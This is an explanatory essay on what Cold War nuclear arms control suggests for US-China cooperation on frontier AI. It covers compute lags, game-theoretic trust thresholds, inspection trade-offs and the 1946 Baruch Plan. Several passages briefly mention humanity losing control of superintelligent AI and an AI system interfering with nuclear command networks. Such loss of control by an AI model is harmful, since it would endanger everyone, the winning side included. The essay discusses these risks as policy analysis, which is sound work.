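# Arms control analogies for AI: what the nuclear arms race suggests about building trust between the United States and China

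## Arms control, frontier AI and the comparison between them

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons. It aims to lower the risk of war, the damage if war comes, or the cost of preparing for it. Most modern arms control developed between the United States and the Soviet Union from the early 1960s, while each kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use against the other. Researchers and former officials now ask whether that experience could help the United States and China, who also distrust each other, to manage frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some consider the Cold War the best guide available. Others think the comparison is misleading, and a few think an AI treaty modelled on nuclear ones would do real harm.

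### The nuclear arms race and its vocabulary

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japanese cities that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and China followed in 1964. At their height in the mid-1980s, the US and Soviet arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons, according to Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Public estimates for the mid-2020s put the world total at about 12,000 warheads. Russia and the United States hold nearly nine in ten of those, while China has roughly 600 and is building more.

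New START is a clear example of arms control. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in 2010, and each agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 long-range warheads.

A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, a notification or a visit, reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes such measures as voluntary and non-binding, often with no means of enforcement, so a state can drop them easily.

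Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for example by counting missile silos in satellite photographs.

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more. Missile submarines helped create it because an attacker could not count on finding them all and so had to expect a devastating reply. Kissinger and Allison recall that even in 1962, US intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation after a *successful* American first strike might kill 62 million Americans.

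Much of this treaty system has since collapsed, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, concludes that the treaty approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work again among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) noted that the comparison with AI was becoming more popular just as the treaties were collapsing. Anyone who proposes nuclear arms control as a model for AI therefore has to specify which decades they mean.

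### Frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies build the leading models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In China, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains, they are technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese firms release their best models for anyone to download. Governments, by contrast, ran the nuclear programmes from the start, which is the first difference Kissinger and Allison tell readers to keep in mind. A government that signed an AI agreement would have to impose it on companies it does not run.

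The scarce input is compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Firms need it for training, which builds a model or changes its behaviour, and for inference, which runs the finished model. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which commentators often count as a decisive advantage, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power is of little use without advanced chips and memory, and that China is short of both, partly because of American export controls.

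Analysts usually measure the lag between Chinese and American models in months, counting the time since the best American model scored what the best Chinese model scores now. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of only three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Towards the end of the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through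 data centres elsewhere in Asia and because American developers had made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder.

These figures are fairly close, given that they come from different tests at different dates and that some describe a single model while others average over years. The disagreement is more about what a lag of this size means. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), calls the American lead "narrow and fragile". Rankings can change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, was third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Qian thinks the benchmarks show a steady lag and that fear of losing makes China seem about to overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese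 AI?* complicates both views. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its firms could not follow American work through distillation, published techniques, stolen secrets and other means. On that estimate, about half of China's closeness to the frontier depends on following American work.

Both governments say they want to lead. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In its current five-year plan, China's government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks.

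Both also say they want to avoid disaster, with different remedies. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its account of the September 2026 summit in Washington affirmed that AI must stay under human control. Trump, speaking in Shenzhen in November, rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence while granting that the technology has some bad elements and that "we have to watch it", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. (In research, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. The Trump administration has used the word, or the initials SI, for AI in general since 2026.)

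Outside observers interpret China's position in opposite ways. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, hold that Beijing favours international rules because it is behind and intends to cheat. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Official statements cannot settle the disagreement, because a government with either intention would have reason to publish them.

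### Who draws the nuclear comparison, and for what

Kissinger and Allison compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2023 to argue for a summit. They reasoned that deadly rivals had once found shared interests, such as keeping the bomb from spreading to other states, and that the United States and China, the only two AI superpowers, could do so again. They warned against simply copying past solutions. Besides the role of private firms, they named two differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is digital, so it can't be counted the way missiles can, and it develops too fast for negotiations that take decades.

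Others have narrower purposes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear precedents for military AI partly because the stakes are comparable and partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence, so they need less explanation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reads past treaties, including nuclear ones, to work out how a cap on training compute might end. A group of American and Chinese security experts, whose proposals appear in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), worries that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

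*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is the fullest review of this literature. Hatz searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain, and selected 43. She sorts them by the problem each is meant to solve.

Some researchers study the years between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test in 1945, when physicists could see that a bomb was possible but nobody had one. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He concluded that a leading AI project could not rely on secrecy to hold off its rivals while it did last-minute safety work.

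A larger group writes about international security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." Under this arrangement, each state could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, and the threat would deter a bid for dominance. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines a patent race with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and prompt a response. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investing in safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

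Other studies look for institutions and agreements that could serve as models. The most popular is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, although most papers that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also explain why copying it directly would fail. The newest studies concern domestic safety regulation and take their lessons from nuclear power, which has independent regulators, liability rules for accidents and compulsory incident reporting. These studies are noticeably more hopeful, perhaps because a domestic regulator does not need a rival's consent.

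Hatz's central finding is that writers use the comparison for several purposes besides copying a policy. They borrow developed concepts, such as deterrence and stability, to describe how AI competition resembles and differs from nuclear competition. They also draw warnings from failed plans, which are informative even if the technologies don't match. Finally, they use the comparison to widen the range of options that people will discuss seriously. Governments in the 1940s debated handing atomic energy to an international body, which makes a proposal for international control of compute sound less outlandish.

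Hatz included works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. The 43 works in the review therefore tend to leave out short, outright rejections of the comparison. This makes the review good evidence of what people who use the comparison get from it, but weaker evidence of how many informed people think it is worth using.

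### A general-purpose technology

Critics object most often that AI is not a weapon. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. Dodge and Hochberg press the point hardest. Arms control counts things and caps them, they argue, and to apply it to AI is a category error. One model may draft a contract, a phishing email and a protein design on the same day, and an inspector would see the same machines throughout. (The authors disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section of their paper where this argument appears, with their editing. The argument is a common one and does not depend on who drafted it.)

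AI is harder to limit by treaty than missiles are. A cap on missiles barely slows a country's economic growth, but a cap on AI might slow it a lot. Cheating is also harder to detect when permitted and forbidden uses look alike. War on the Rocks adds that nobody yet knows how useful AI will be in war, and great powers are reluctant to give up an advantage they cannot measure.

Hatz replies that the comparison can teach something without a close match, and that understanding *why* a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This seems right, but it only defends the comparison as a way of thinking. It does not answer the objection to an actual treaty, because a government would still need a way to tell whether its rival is cheating.

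A second answer to the critics is that AI software runs on chips, which are physical objects that only a small number of suppliers make. Several of the works in Hatz's review propose governing chips the way the nuclear regime governs enriched uranium and plutonium. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that focusing on hardware could make verification no harder than what nuclear negotiators have handled before, if the methods are developed in time. The parallel is imperfect because chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to find, and because copies of a trained model can spread after its release in a way that has no nuclear equivalent.

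Dodge and Hochberg partly agree about the hardware. They want the United States and its allies to control chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access as tightly as possible, but against China and without an agreement. They doubt that any inspection regime could police such inputs. So the dispute is more about whether a rival would ever let someone else control its hardware than about whether AI can be controlled through hardware.

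Nuclear technology, like AI, was never purely military, because power stations use the same physics as weapons. Authors cite this as one of the likenesses in favour of the comparison, but the history makes it awkward support. Under President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953, the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy, and Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes.

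### The words "arms race"

The other general objection is to the term "arms race" itself. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject it as a description of AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is not a weapon system, though they accept that military uses of AI could start an arms race. Many prefer "technology race". The choice of term matters mainly because repeating "arms race" might make the description true.

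The security dilemma explains how declaring a race can start one. Leaders in Washington announce a race, spend heavily and remove rules that slow developers down. Leaders in Beijing conclude that they must respond, and their response confirms what Washington had said. Rendall and colleagues fear this sequence because they see three dangers in a race: the other side might win, the race might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of the resulting AI systems. Loss of control has no counterpart in earlier arms races, and it would harm the winner too.

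*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the charge, which is that the story of a US-China race began as a fiction, is promoted almost entirely in the West, and hides a real race among American companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the phrase's role in domestic politics. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who argued when announcing a hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

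Politicians clearly use the race as an argument against regulation, as Cruz did in his statement, but there is less evidence that calling it a race changes what Beijing does. Chinese planners would still have American export controls and spending to react to, no matter what anyone in Washington called the contest.

McNamara agrees that talk of an arms race intensifies competition, but he would keep the analogy because it reminds people where unmanaged competition between great powers can lead. Dodge and Hochberg go further and deny that the words matter much. Following the strategist Colin Gray, they hold that arms races are about politics. In their view, the United States and China want differently ordered worlds, and their rivalry in technology follows from that. The language of China's five-year plan gives this view some support, but it does not refute the narrower claim by Rendall and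 colleagues that China is not yet racing towards *superintelligence*. A country can compete hard to sell AI and to equip its army with it without racing to build superintelligence, and a rival that talks as if it were already doing so may push it to start.

The nuclear comparison can support either a race or negotiation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI first, invoking the crash programme that built the bomb. A year earlier, Kissinger and Allison had proposed talks, drawing on the decades of bargaining that followed the bomb.

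## How rivals can cooperate before they trust each other

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the classic account of why enemies limit their weapons together, economist Thomas Schelling and political scientist Morton Halperin argued that even bitter enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, spending less on preparing for one, and limiting the damage if it comes. Two governments can act on that interest even while each hopes the other will fall.

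Sceptics doubt that the shared interest goes very far. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, complains that academics enjoy designing agreements that would work only if hostile states were willing to give up weapons their own plans depend on. John Maurer finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments have pursued arms control to disarm, to stabilise a rivalry or to gain an advantage, and have often had several of these aims in one negotiation. A rival that offers to talk may therefore want safety, an advantage, or both.

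### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists reduce the problem to two states that can each hold back or race. A state's payoff is R if both hold back, T if it races while the other holds back, P if both race, and S if it holds back while the other races.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back. Its next best outcome is for both to hold back, then for both to race, and its worst is to hold back alone. Racing is better for each side whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Most theorists of international cooperation assume this game, as Branislav Slantchev noted in his 2006 review of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. They then have to explain why a state would ever pass up the gain from cheating. One common answer is that it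 expects to deal with the same rival again and fears retaliation.

In the assurance game, each state's best outcome is mutual restraint, and its second best is to race ahead while the other holds back. It races only because it fears that the other will. People who disagree about AI treaties often disagree about which game the United States and China are in. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, which would mean that China, at least, prefers winning to mutual restraint. But if Rendall and colleagues are right that the winner of an AI race could lose control of what it built, both governments have some reason to prefer mutual restraint, whether or not they recognize it.

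The security dilemma can turn an assurance game into a race. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look like weapons for defence. A state that builds tanks may want them only for defence, but its neighbour can't tell and buys tanks too. Fortresses don't cause this problem because they can't be used to invade.

Another review of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* credits Kydd with showing that two peaceful states can reason correctly from what they know and still end up in an arms race. The reviewer also concludes from the book that most spirals are probably not tragedies of this kind, and that often at least one of the states really does want to exploit the other.

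### How much trust is enough

Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual restraint to exploitation. Let p be the probability that a state assigns to this, and suppose that a trustworthy rival holds back while an exploitative one races. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back pays if

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

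Here P − S is how much a state loses by trusting a rival that exploits that trust, and R − T is how much it loses by racing against a rival that would have held back.

Suppose a state values mutual restraint (R) at 4, racing while its rival holds back (T) at 3, mutual racing (P) at 2, and holding back while its rival races (S) at 0. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what restraint is worth to Washington or Beijing. With these values, holding back is the better choice only if the state thinks the probability that its rival will hold back (p) is above 2/3. A state that puts p at 0.6 expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer mutual restraint and thinks its rival probably would too. The rival may well be making the same calculation. If both put p at 0.6, both race, and each then has a new reason to distrust the other.

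Verification reduces the harm from misplaced trust. If early warning lets a state respond before its rival's cheating has done much damage, S, the state's payoff from holding back while its rival cheats, might rise from 0 to 1, and the trust threshold drops to 1/2. The state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at 0.6 now holds back too, though it trusts its rival no more than before. If the warning came so early that S equalled P, the payoff when neither side holds back, the threshold would be zero, and a state could accept a deal with a rival it did not trust at all.

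In the prisoner's dilemma, even a country certain that its rival will cooperate does better by cheating, because cheating on a cooperative rival brings a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. Verification can still help, because a country whose cheating is discovered early gains little from it, possibly less than it would have gained from mutual cooperation.

All this treats governments as rational calculators. In his later textbook, *International Relations Theory*, Kydd admits that this assumption is clearly false as a description, though perhaps close enough in some contexts. Wheeler (2008) raises a deeper objection, taken from the philosopher Martin Hollis. A pure egoist will exploit someone whenever it is profitable, and trust requires people who would pass up such a chance, so a theory like Kydd's leaves out the trust it is supposed to explain. This probably matters little while the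 payoffs stay the same, since a rival that gains nothing by cheating is safe to deal with whatever its character. It matters more if a new technology suddenly makes cheating very profitable.

### Why a gesture has to cost something

A state that starts with p at 0.40 will race in this example, with or without early warning. Its rival could try to change its mind by making a costly gesture, such as scrapping weapons or withdrawing troops. Suppose a trustworthy state would make the gesture with probability 0.8 and an exploitative one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the observer who sees it should now put p at

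(0.40 × 0.8) / (0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73

which is above the threshold of 2/3. Silence is informative too. If the observer was expecting a gesture and none came, p should fall to about 0.14.

If trustworthy and exploitative states would both give a friendly speech with probability 0.9, the speech leaves p, the probability that the other state is trustworthy, at 0.40. A sacrifice that an exploitative state would find much harder to make helps tell the two apart. Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who withdrew forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A Soviet leadership that still planned to dominate Europe would have been giving up the means to do it.

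A concession can also be too risky to make, because a trustworthy state that fears exploitation won't give up anything it might need to defend itself. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe a long-running dispute over whether peaceful states can overcome this problem. Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, expect even peaceful states to end up competing. Their opponents think such states can always signal their intentions with a concession that is big enough to be credible without being too risky. Yoder and Haynes note that there has been little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

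A country can keep the risk down by making several small gestures. With the same probabilities, the first gesture raises p from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.8, if each is independent evidence. Charles Osgood's GRIT, a strategy of small, announced concessions that invite the other side to reciprocate, relies on evidence accumulating in this way.

The credibility of a reassuring gesture may also depend on who bears the risk if it fails. Bowen's 2021 dissertation, *Getting Your Message Across*, examines nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States. It argues that American policymakers believe a signal when the leaders who send it risk their own political position, and disbelieve it when those leaders could shift the consequences of failure onto their country. Leaders have good reason to avoid that risk. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes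 that supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow all worry that if they look too eager, the other side might demand concessions on something else. If Bowen is right, the political risk that discourages leaders from making a gesture would also make it convincing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that AI makes signalling harder. It considers a scenario in which the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival, and asks how the country could persuade them not to attack first. One difficulty is that the balance of power would shift. A sacrifice that looks large today might be trivial next to what the United States could later gain, so an aggressive government could make it, wait, and then break its word. In the example above, the probability that an exploitative state makes the gesture would rise from 0.2 towards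 0.8, and the gesture would stop being informative. Another difficulty is that governments change. A rival can learn little from even a sincere promise about how the next president would act, or how overwhelming power would change the current one.

A government can try to commit itself, for instance with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. They are more hopeful about cases where the rival is unsure whether AI can confer a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it against the rival. Modest reassurance might then be enough to stop the rival from going to war.

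The same paper cites evidence that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. If that view persists, Beijing may judge Washington's intentions partly by what American companies do. A gesture from the US government will then be less convincing if the companies are visibly racing.

### The trouble with letting inspectors in

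States rarely sign arms control agreements, despite how much verification can do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can always show that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look. With enough monitoring, the other side would spot any violation at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other.

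Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is difficult because an inspection open enough to catch cheating may also reveal where a base is easiest to attack, or how little ammunition it has. They model this transparency-security trade-off as a deal between one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The first state will comply only if the likelihood and consequences of being caught outweigh the expected gain from cheating, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. But the more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep to the deal, so there is also a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement will hold, even though both states would be better off with one.

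Inspections still require some trust. The inspecting state no longer has to trust the state it inspects, but the inspected state has to trust the inspector not to take advantage of its access.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing international inspectors. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Office also protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that without this trade-off between proving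 compliance and protecting Saddam, Iraq would have let the inspectors in and the 2003 war would not have happened, though this explanation relies heavily on a single cause.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could watch the shipyard. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors on the ground could have kept track. Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which was relying on a British guarantee against Germany, might then have stopped believing in it.

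The CIA noted in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union conceal less but would also make the United States reveal more about itself. Most later agreements between the two countries covered only weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

Together these three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The trade-off clearly arose in important places, but it may not have caused all of that arming. Other scholars blame domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object mainly because the other side won't accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make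 arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest three things that might ease the trade-off. A third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, if both sides thought it was impartial and neither had infiltrated it. Better sensors would let each side see more from outside. Negotiators can also limit inspections to places where inspectors will learn little beyond whether the state is complying, as in the nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases.

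Openness also helps, because outsiders can learn a lot about an open society without sending inspectors. During the Cold War, the United States thought its own openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, so it pushed for inspections, which the Soviets resisted. The United States seems likely to have the same dispute with China.

### Which technologies allow limits

Almost all technology has civilian uses, and states have limited plenty of it anyway. Critics of AI treaties often say that AI has too many civilian uses to control, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two other features matter more. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, judging by things like the technology's size, production method and location, and how fast its owners could convert it. Inspectors have to look more closely when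 the two uses are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more secrets inspectors will come across while they look.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 military technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
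| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2: long-range rockets since 1970; space technology to 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on three, two of them with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles | Agreements on all, though victors imposed three on defeated states; little or restricted inspection |
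| Hard to tell apart | High | 5: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, without verification |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear facilities are separate from most of a country's military and economy, so inspectors who visit one learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

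Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as technology advanced. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United States was confident that its own intelligence could recognise a Soviet violation. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

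Some historians blame the failure of the talks on worsening relations between the superpowers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks were already stuck before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same two governments signed a missile treaty that June. This is good evidence that the technology mattered. The data set as a whole is less conclusive than it looks. Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 cases and no case that contradicted it, but they coded the cases and judged the fit themselves. They count motor vehicles as strong support, though it isn't obvious that any government wanted a treaty on them.

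### AI software and AI chips

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom row of the table, which they call the "dead zone". The purpose of a military AI system may be visible only in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. Because armies and companies will use AI for so much else, states will fear that even a small disclosure could expose other weapons or valuable products. Vaynman and Volpe expect this to prevent limits on military AI even if both sides want them.

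For technologies in the dead zone, they advise regulating behaviour, because other states can observe what a government does with a weapon even if they can't check whether it has one. They acknowledge that this means nobody can respond until the damage is done. That may be tolerable for many cyberattacks, but much less so for anyone whose main fear is losing control of a superintelligent system.

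The best counterargument is that a treaty could limit chips instead of software. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, so their cases don't test this. They do say that most of the technologies they excluded would score badly on both scales, and that must be true of ordinary microprocessors, which are in so many products. But the chips that train frontier AI are expensive, and developers use them by the thousand in large data centres, so they are easier to find and count than software and less widespread than computer chips in general.

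But an inspector still can't see what the chips are for, as Dodge and Hochberg point out. One way round this is a rule that covers every very large training run, civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motorised vehicles. Spies could then have checked compliance without telling tractor factories from tank factories, but the ban would have meant giving up tractors too. A cap on compute would sacrifice less, although how much less depends on how high the cap is.

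In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states could eventually check rules on large-scale chip use inside data centres while keeping models, data and code confidential. Nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the tools this would need. If they worked, checking AI would be more like checking nuclear technology, which inspectors can examine closely without learning much about anything else.

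## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and plans for an international AI authority

American officials began thinking about international control of nuclear energy before they had a working bomb. In September 1944 two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the history from such warnings to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up under certain conditions.

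### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and Baruch's changes

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to prepare a plan. Most of the ideas came from the committee's technical advisers, who included David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They concluded that inspecting national nuclear plants would not be enough, and proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could keep their power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that it couldn't go into a bomb. (Denaturing doesn't actually work, though the advisers believed it did.)

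The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. A government could still seize the plants on its soil, but everyone would notice. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the advisers estimated that that government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to go to war with conventional weapons. The report proposed no penalties. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme depended on US-Soviet cooperation.

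President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the report considerably, for example by leaving most mining and refining to private companies. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted no country to be able to veto it. The Soviet Union, like every permanent member of the UN Security Council, could veto the council's decisions. The United States had itself insisted on this power a year earlier, partly because Congress would not let others order American troops into action.

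Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. The United States would then have handed over information and facilities in stages. It promised to dispose of its bombs once effective safeguards were working, but did not say when that would be. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at the beginning, while the United States would have given up little until late and could have abandoned the process with little to lose.

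Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before knowing whether anyone would check the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe Moscow never expected Washington to accept and made the offer for propaganda.

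In December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test. By then the American stockpile had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

### Why it failed

The most visible obstacle was the order of steps. Oppenheimer's group had not wanted to write about stages, because stages implied distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. Bush wanted stages because the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946 while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, and the bomb compensated for the lost troops. Giving up the bomb early would make the United States the weaker side, but waiting would require the Soviet Union to rely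 on an American promise to give it up later.

The American monopoly made this hard to fix, because the two sides had nothing comparable to give up at the same time. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Hatz, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave Moscow grounds for thinking so, since it reassured American readers that the practical experience of running the plants, a major source of US superiority, would remain with the United States.

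A fairer plan might also have failed. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear research in 1944 and sped it up after Hiroshima, and if Stalin was determined to have a bomb, no sequence of steps would have satisfied him. Soviet negotiators accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and offered almost nothing on hidden ones, which is consistent with such determination. But Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have studied the Soviet side much less, and the United States never made an offer that would have tested Soviet intentions. In 1947 Moscow suggested that the control agency could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans may have missed an opportunity by not asking which cases those were.

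Secrecy made compromise harder on both sides. The United States had released so little information that the Soviet delegate dismissed a scientific committee's findings on control as "hypothetical and conditional". The Soviet government did not want foreigners to see how badly the war had damaged the country. Secrecy also left American officials guessing about Soviet progress. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, thought the Soviets would need about 20 years to build a bomb, while Bush and Conant said three or four, and it took four. Anyone who believed Groves had little reason to hurry or make concessions.

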